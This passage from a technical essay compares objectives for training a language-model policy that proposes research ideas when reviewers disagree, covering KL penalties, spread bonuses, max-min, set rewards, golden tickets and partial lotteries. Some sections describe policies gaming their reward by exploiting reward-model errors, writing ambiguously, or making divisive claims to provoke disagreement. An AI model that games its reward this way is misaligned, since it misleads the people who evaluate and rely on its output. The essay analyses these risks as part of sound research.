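Some developers reverse the penalty and use KL(π_ref ‖ π), which heavily punishes a policy for dropping what the starting model would write. In experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual penalty led to a single style of solution and the reversed one to several. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the penalty changes the best policy to π(x) = β × π_ref(x) / (Λ − m(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the running example at β = 0.1, this gives A 87%, B 8% and D 5%. That is a real improvement for B and D, but it depends on the scale of the rewards.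 If all the scores were ten times as large, A would have 98.6%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) likewise concludes that the reversed penalty fails when rewards are too large.

With the reversed penalty, the objective still depends on the reviewers' scores only through m(x). The two averages can be swapped for any penalty that doesn't involve those scores, so changing to another such penalty can make the policy more varied but can't make it respond to how divided the reviewers are.

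### Trained policies compared with the formula

The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to convergence. Real training stops earlier, and the evidence on how close it gets to that policy is mixed.

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to answer 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. Under the formula, the two answers should keep their original ratio, so it doesn't explain why any run settled on 2. Chance events during training evidently reduce diversity further than the objective requires.

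Their experiment with creative questions showed much less collapse. Two standard training methods raised the average reward from 10.9 to about 15, while the number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. The answers became somewhat more alike in meaning (the diversity score fell from 0.22 to 0.19) but more varied in wording. This was a single test of a small model, but open-ended questions are more like requests for research ideas than a choice between 1 and 2 is.

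A developer who wants more variety can raise β, but the effect on performance depends on the task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers accuracy on the training problems. The penalty helps when the starting model is capable and hurts when it is weak. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares six values of β on tasks with checkable answers. At the highest value, 0.3, a small model trained on the PantryPlan task kept all its original diversity and solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries, slightly more than with a rival method that replays earlier solutions. On the MathIR task, the same penalty cut the success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for the rival method.

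Common training methods also normalise the reward before the policy learns from it. To train their idea-writing policy, Tong and colleagues subtract the average reward of a group of ideas and divide by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one each of A, B and D, A's lead of 0.4 over B becomes 1.6. The lead would still become 1.6 if all the scores were ten times closer together, so the policy responds as strongly to a trivial difference as to a large one. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that when rewards come from people with different preferences, this step biases learning toward the majority or toward preferences that are easier to learn. Training may therefore favour consensus more strongly than the plain mean objective implies.

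### When the mean favours a divisive idea

The idea with the highest mean isn't always the one with the broadest support. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader who judge summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

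The short and long summaries have higher mean rewards than the medium one, though each is loved by one type and considered worthless by the other two. A Borda count ranks the medium summary first, so training on pooled comparisons does too. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy that maximises the mean would write a medium summary less than 2% of the time.

They found a similar contrast in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate how strongly each of three political groups favoured each option. The winner under the Borda count was only the second or third choice of every group, while the winner under the average was "not at all likely", the top choice of Republicans. Because they compared only three groups and inferred the strength of preferences from a model, the result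 is more useful as an illustration of the difference than as a measurement of it.

A minority can therefore win under the mean if it feels strongly enough. In the earlier variation with a maximum score of 10, where two 9s raise B's mean to 5.4, the policy would write B 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A low β concentrates the policy on the idea with the highest mean, which here is one that three of five reviewers dislike. The policy would then write the majority's favourite as rarely as it wrote B before. This is hard to achieve on a bounded scale, because enthusiasts can't go above the top score. With the original maximum of 7, an idea that three of the five reviewers score 3 can't average more than 4.6.

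### When the spread still matters

Modelling the spread can change the policy indirectly, by improving the estimate of the mean. Suppose two ideas each win 60% of their comparisons with a reference idea that everyone scores the same. Reviewers disagree more about the first idea, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, than about the second, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the first idea's mean must be about 0.5 above the reference and the second's about 0.13 above. A Bradley–Terry model gives both ideas the same reward, while a model that also learns the spread ranks the contested idea higher. At β = 0.1, that difference would make the contested idea about 45 times as likely as the other.

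Fang and colleagues tested whether better reward models of this kind produce better policies. They trained a small chatbot against several reward models and had a separate, larger reward model judge the results. Policies trained against a majority-label model or an ordinary mean-and-variance model soon got worse because they learned to exploit errors in the reward. The policy trained against their own model, which uses extra labels to fix the scale of the spread, remained stable. Predicting a spread wasn't enough by itself, since the ordinary mean-and-variance model did no better than the majority-label model. The policy trained against a plain Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares didn't show the same rapid decline. The judge gave each answer a single score, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the policies served people with minority preferences.

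A developer can also use the spread outside the policy's training. For instance, a funder could send ideas with a wide predicted spread to more reviewers or pay for a pilot study, but only if such ideas are still available. Of 1,000 ideas from the policy trained at β = 0.1, about 18 would resemble B and two would resemble D. The funder would find far more contested ideas in the starting model's output.

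The derivation also doesn't apply if the developer transforms each reviewer's score before averaging. Squaring the scores gives averages of 25 for A, 25 for B and 24 for D, so B now ties with A. The average of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, and B's variance of 3.84 makes up for its lower mean. Squaring after averaging instead gives 25, 21.2 and 19.4, which ignores the variance and leaves the ranking unchanged.

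Transforming the scores can also hurt minorities. If the judge always sides with the majority and counts a tie as half a win, Tong and colleagues' win-rate reward is 1 for A and 0.25 each for B and D. At β = 0.1, the formula then gives A a probability of 99.9%, compared with 53% for mean scores on the same 0-to-1 scale.

### The case for the mean

The best defence of optimising the mean is that it does what many people would want from a collective decision. It achieves the highest possible average approval among reviewers, which in the running example is the 5.0 that A provides. It also treats reviewers equally and, unlike a majority vote, accounts for how strongly each of them feels.

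If each score is an unbiased estimate of an idea's true merit and every idea has the same number of reviews, the idea with the highest mean is the best guess for the best idea. The spread in scores is then only error, and a funder who rewarded it would be rewarding noise. Rewarding disagreement would also push a policy towards provoking it. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in their Norwegian data to ambiguous applications, and a policy could easily learn to write ambiguously.

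Shirali and colleagues also argue that adding a constant to all of one reviewer's scores shouldn't change how a fair rule ranks the ideas, because it doesn't change any of that reviewer's comparisons. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the reviewers' rewards meet this requirement, and equal weights are the natural choice. Choosing the idea with the highest minimum score, for instance, doesn't meet it. In the running example, that rule selects A, whose lowest score is 5. Adding 10 to every score from reviewers 3, 4 and 5 changes nobody's preferences, but it raises B's lowest score to 7 while A's stays at 5, so the rule now selects B.

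This argument is strong for data that consist only of comparisons. It is much weaker when reviewers score on a shared scale with agreed meanings, such as 6 for "worth funding", because adding 10 to a reviewer's scores would then change what the scores mean. Research funders usually have scores of this kind.

The argument from merit also assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in value. If an idea that deserves a 7 is worth ten times as much as one that deserves a 5, the idea with the highest mean score may not have the highest expected value, even if every reviewer is unbiased. The developer could convert each score to an estimate of value and optimise the mean of those estimates instead.

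Even if the mean identifies the best idea, the policy should not necessarily write that idea almost every time. Suppose the reviewers' disagreements are random errors of the same size for all three ideas. With five reviews per idea, A's lead of 0.4 over B is about a third of its standard error. Assuming a normal distribution and no other information, there is roughly a 63% chance that A is better than B. A funder who can support only one project should still choose A, but a 63% chance is a weak reason for a policy to write A 98% of the time.

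The objective also scores each idea separately, so ten near-copies of A get the same total reward as ten different ideas of the same quality. A funder usually gets less from the second copy than from the first. If the funder had money for three projects and took the policy's first three suggestions, all three would be versions of A 94% of the time.

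## Objectives that let minority judgments count

A developer can keep the reviewers' scores and change what the policy maximises. Some alternatives to the mean combine each idea's scores differently, and others evaluate several ideas together. In the examples below, the starting model is equally likely to write A, B or D, and β is 0.5 unless another value is given. For comparison, when the policy maximises the mean, it writes A 57% of the time, B 26% and D 17%.

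### Rewarding strong support

An upper quantile rewards an idea for how much its keenest reviewers like it. The q-quantile of an idea's scores is

Q_q(x) = the lowest score s such that at least a share q of reviewers give x a score of s or less

With five reviewers and q = 0.8, this is the second-highest score, which is 5 for A and 7 for both B and D. The policy writes B and D each almost half the time, and A about 1% of the time.

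One weakness is that an idea with five 7s gets the same reward as B, so the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer it. The reward can also change abruptly with q, since B gets 3 at q = 0.6 and 7 at q = 0.61. Averaging the quantile with the mean gives the unanimous idea a higher reward than B and halves the size of the jump. At q = 0.8, the unanimous idea then gets 7, B gets 5.8, D gets 5.7 and A gets 5.

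Another option is a bonus for spread:

reward = mean + k × standard deviation

The standard deviations are 0 for A, 1.96 for B and 2.15 for D. B's reward exceeds A's once k passes about 0.2, and D's exceeds A's at about 0.28. At k = 0.5, the rewards are 5.0 for A, 5.6 for B and 5.5 for D, and the policy writes A 15% of the time, B 47% and D 38%. For a reward model that predicts normal distributions, the bonus gives the same reward as a quantile, because Fang and colleagues calculate the quantile by setting k to Φ⁻¹(q). A k of 0.2 corresponds to the 58th percentile, slightly above the median.

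If the bonus is large enough, the policy can gain by making a sceptic's score even lower. D's scores are the same as B's except that one sceptic gives a 2 instead of a 3, yet D gets the higher reward once k passes about 1.03. Squaring the scores before averaging them also helps B and D, but with squaring, lowering a score always lowers the reward.

A modest bonus might not change many funding decisions. Carson and colleagues re-ranked projects in four sets of review scores using the mild preference for variance they had found among biomedical scientists. On average, this changed the rank of 58% of projects but only about 5% of funding decisions. Using the stronger preference of scientists who worked close to the topic changed 10% of funding decisions.

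### Penalising spread

Developers can have a good reason to subtract the spread instead of adding it. With k = 0.5, this penalty leaves A at 5.0 but lowers B to 3.6 and D to 3.3, and the policy then writes A 91% of the time. Ranking by a low quantile has a similar effect, because the second-lowest score is 5 for A and 3 for B and D. A distributional reward model can therefore entrench the consensus more strongly than a model that predicts only the mean.

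The penalty guards against errors in the reward model. A wide predicted spread can mean that the model's prediction is uncertain, so penalising it keeps the policy among ideas the model can score reliably. Fang and colleagues tested this by choosing among existing answers instead of training a policy. For each of 500 prompts, their reward model picked the chatbot answer with the highest predicted score at a given quantile, and a larger reward model scored the choice. Answers picked at lower quantiles scored higher. But as in their policy experiment, the larger model gave each answer only a single score, which can't show whether the penalty also removed answers that a minority would have loved.

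To protect against the model's errors without punishing disagreement among people, a developer could train several reward models on different samples of the reviews. Suppose each of five models predicts that 40% of reviewers would give B a 7 and 60% would give it a 3. For some unfamiliar idea, two of the models predict that everyone would give a 7, and three predict that everyone would give a 3. Pooling the five predictions produces the same distribution for both ideas, but only B is contested. The other idea is one that the models don't know how to judge. The developer could treat the two kinds of spread differently:

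reward = mean + k × (spread within each model's prediction) − c × (spread between the models' means)

Penalizing disagreement between the five models' means catches only errors that differ between models. If all five overrate the same kind of idea, their means agree and there is no penalty.

Max-min objectives are cautious in another way. They look after whichever reviewer is least satisfied, by choosing the policy π that maximises

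the lowest value, over reviewers i, of Σ π(x) × r_i(x)

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that Fang and colleagues cite, applies this idea to groups of raters. In the running example, every reviewer gives A a 5. If the policy sometimes produced B or D, reviewer 3's average score would fall below 5, so without a KL penalty the policy produces only A.

Max-min protects a minority from a policy it strongly dislikes. If four reviewers gave an idea a 7 and the fifth gave it a 1, the mean would favour that idea over A, but max-min would favour A. That is a reasonable safeguard if the fifth reviewer thinks the experiment is dangerous. But max-min gives a minority a veto while giving no weight to its enthusiasm, and a reviewer who marks everything harshly can decide every case.

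### Choosing several ideas at once

The objectives so far still give each idea one reward. The random-reviewer method from the previous section instead draws one of several policies π_i for each request, each trained on one reviewer's scores:

π(x) = average over i of π_i(x)

With a weak KL penalty, B, A and D appear in the ratio 2:1:2. This variety lowers the ideas' mean score to 4.6, compared with 5.0 for A alone. Reviewers also have no reason to exaggerate, because a reviewer's scores matter only when the draw picks that reviewer, and honest scores then give the reviewer what they want.

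This method needs a per-rater model or an ensemble like the one Halpern and colleagues propose. Their outlier filter could remove a small school of thought. Its test for each ranking is based on how much the whole population disagrees, so it is most likely to remove dissenters where the consensus is strongest. In the running example, even the most typical ranking (A, B, D) conflicts with a random reviewer's preferences about 43% of the time, so a ranking that puts B first, at 50%, hardly stands out. But in a field where the typical ranking conflicts with researchers' preferences only 10% of the time, a school of thought at 50% could count as an outlier.

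Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users a range of answers, one from each policy, for tasks such as brainstorming. A developer can train for this directly by scoring a whole set of ideas S:

F(S) = average over reviewers of the highest score each gives to any idea in S

| Set | Best score for reviewers 1 to 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, or ten copies of A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| A and B | 7, 7, 5, 5, 5 | 5.8 |
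| B and D | 7, 7, 3, 7, 7 | 6.2 |
| A, B and D | 7, 7, 5, 7, 7 | 6.6 |

The full set contains a favourite for every reviewer. To train the policy, the developer can reward each idea by how much the set's value would fall without it, which is 0.4 for A and 0.8 each for B and D. A second copy of any idea adds nothing, so this reward encourages varied ideas.

The average is 6.6 only if each reviewer can pick one idea and ignore the other two. A funder with money for only one project still has to choose among them, and the average would be 4.7 if reviewers had to rate all three.

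Scoring a set also requires a per-rater model, because a distributional model doesn't record which reviewers gave the high scores. If the same two reviewers had given all the 7s, B and D together would score only 4.6 instead of 6.2.

### A misread proposal

Another proposal, E (unrelated to the E in the section on distributional reward models), is muddled. Four reviewers see this and give it a 2, but Reviewer 3 misreads it as a clever idea and gives it a 6.

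| Reward | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Highest score | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Second-highest score | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Mean + 0.5 × standard deviation | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Rewarding the highest score puts E above A. The random-reviewer method also promotes E, because it is now reviewer 3's favourite. The mix becomes 40% B, 40% D and 20% E, with no A. The set objective makes the same mistake, since B, D and E together score 6.8, compared with 6.6 for A, B and D. If reviewer 3 reread E and lowered its score to 2, the set with E would score only 6.2.

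Using the second-highest score means a proposal needs two supporters, which rejects E but would also reject a brilliant proposal that only one reviewer understood. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly loving a bad proposal, and one researcher in five would love a certain good but unorthodox one.

| Rule | Bad proposal passes | Unorthodox proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter out of five | 23% | 67% |
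| Two supporters out of five | 2% | 26% |
| Two supporters out of ten | 9% | 62% |

With five reviewers, requiring a second supporter removes about nine tenths of the bad proposals that a one-supporter rule would accept, but also more than half of the good ones. Doubling the panel to ten recovers most of the good proposals and still accepts far fewer bad ones than the one-supporter rule. The calculation assumes that reviewers err independently, which they wouldn't if a proposal misled many of them.

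### Policies that learn to divide reviewers

A policy rewarded for disagreement could learn to provoke it by making divisive claims as well as by writing vaguely. Suppose it takes an idea that every reviewer scores 5 and adds a claim that one school's favourite method makes the others obsolete. Two reviewers raise their scores to 7 and three lower theirs to 3. The mean falls from 5.0 to 4.6, but the reward rises from 5 to 5.6 with a spread bonus of k = 0.5, or to 7 if the reward is the second-highest score.

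Restating ideas in neutral words, as Gu and colleagues do, would help with a provocative tone but not a provocative claim, and it might not remove ambiguity. To check for ambiguity, a developer could ask the reviewers who liked an idea to describe what the project would do. If their descriptions don't match, the score probably reflects vague writing.

The random-reviewer and set objectives don't reward disagreement itself, because an idea gains nothing from the reviewers who dislike it. But they let a policy earn reward by scoring well on a model of one reviewer, which usually has larger errors to exploit than an average over five reviewers.

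### Golden tickets

Some research funders already let one reviewer overrule the rest. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes golden tickets, or wildcards, which let each reviewer pick one proposal per funding call. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given its reviewers a "decisive vote" of this kind since 2017, in a programme where they don't know who the applicants are. Its board gives the chosen proposals the highest priority. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation also uses wildcards. According to Science Business, the NSF became interested in them because consensus decisions may reward the least divisive proposals. The NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes a trial.

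A golden ticket resembles the highest-score rule, but each reviewer can use it only once. Reviewer 3 would use a ticket on E only if E seemed better than everything else in the pile. A reward model has no such limit unless the developer sets one, for example by letting each simulated reviewer promote only one idea in a hundred.

When reviewers choose which proposal to support with the ticket also matters. Feliciani points out that reviewers who choose before seeing their colleagues' opinions may use the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. Those who choose after the discussion may back down when they learn that everyone else dislikes the proposal. Because so few proposals win this way, a statistical evaluation of the outcomes would take many years.

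Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tests the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang used several rules to choose which of these papers would have filled the extra places if the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year. Wang then compared the chosen papers' citations over two years with those of a random draw from the rejected papers. The gains are in percentile points, where a paper at the 60th percentile has more citations than 60% of that year's submissions.

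| Rule for the extra places | Gain over a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Largest variance | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule measures the gap between a paper's two highest scores, after adjusting for the mean and the number of reviewers. It did no better than chance, and 7.75 points worse than taking the papers with the next-best means. Wang also paired rejected papers that had the same mean score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance threshold. Across 698 pairs, that reviewer's support made almost no difference to citations (0.2 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8).

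This is direct evidence on lone supporters, whom studies of funded grants mostly miss. It is discouraging for them, but less so for small groups of supporters. B's two highest scores are equal, so by Wang's measure it has no lone supporter. The variance rule, which would favour B and D, beat the lone-supporter rule by 3 points, although its advantage over a lottery could be due to chance.

Choosing papers by their highest single score did only about a point worse than choosing by the mean, mostly because papers with one very high score tend to have high means too. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that the mean already predicted, choosing by the remainder was no better than a lottery. A developer who gives extra weight to high scores might therefore lose little in average citations, but shouldn't expect to gain any.

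The test has important limits. The reviewers scored papers without having a golden ticket, so they never had to decide which one paper deserved it. A reviewer with a real ticket might use knowledge that the scores don't reflect. Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and citations reflect majority opinion. The average could also hide a few great successes, which golden tickets are meant to find.

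Villum's programme could provide better evidence, since its reviewers have cast real decisive votes for years. But Wang notes that the published study of it relies on interviews and surveys about risk, and doesn't compare the results of the chosen projects with those of projects selected under another rule.

### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery treats every proposal above a quality threshold equally and draws the winners at random. If the threshold is a mean of 4, A, B and D each have a one-in-three chance and E has none. Contested proposals can stay in the draw, but disagreement among reviewers doesn't improve their odds. A proposal with one 7 and four 2s is excluded because its mean is only 3.

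The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses such a draw in 1000 Ideas, a programme for high-risk research that began in 2019. Vingre explains in *Funding high-risk research* that the fund's board first checks anonymous applications for plausibility. An international jury then decides which are good enough to fund, and a partly random process selects from that pool. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) found that with the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less for success, while signs of novelty and unusual interdisciplinary work mattered more. A fair draw can only stop a final ranking from counting against unusual applicants, so the jury still has to let them into the pool.

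The funded projects' citations varied more than those of FWF's ordinary grants, and about a fifth of grant holders said that their original approach had failed. A funder of risky research hopes to see this, but the lottery may not be the cause, because the programme also hides applicants' names, gives smaller grants and asks for risky ideas.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has used a partial lottery for small grants since 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality check. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied rather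 than from the draw. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

A lottery also discards the information in the ranking. In Wang's data, ranking by the mean beat a random draw by 6.6 points. The gap is probably smaller for a funder, because Wang drew from all rejected papers, including the weakest, while funders draw only from proposals that pass a threshold.

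Giving every idea above the threshold the same reward doesn't reproduce a partial lottery, because the best policy keeps the starting model's preference for conventional ideas. To give all these ideas equal chances, developers would have to generate many ideas, group the near-copies and draw from the groups at random.
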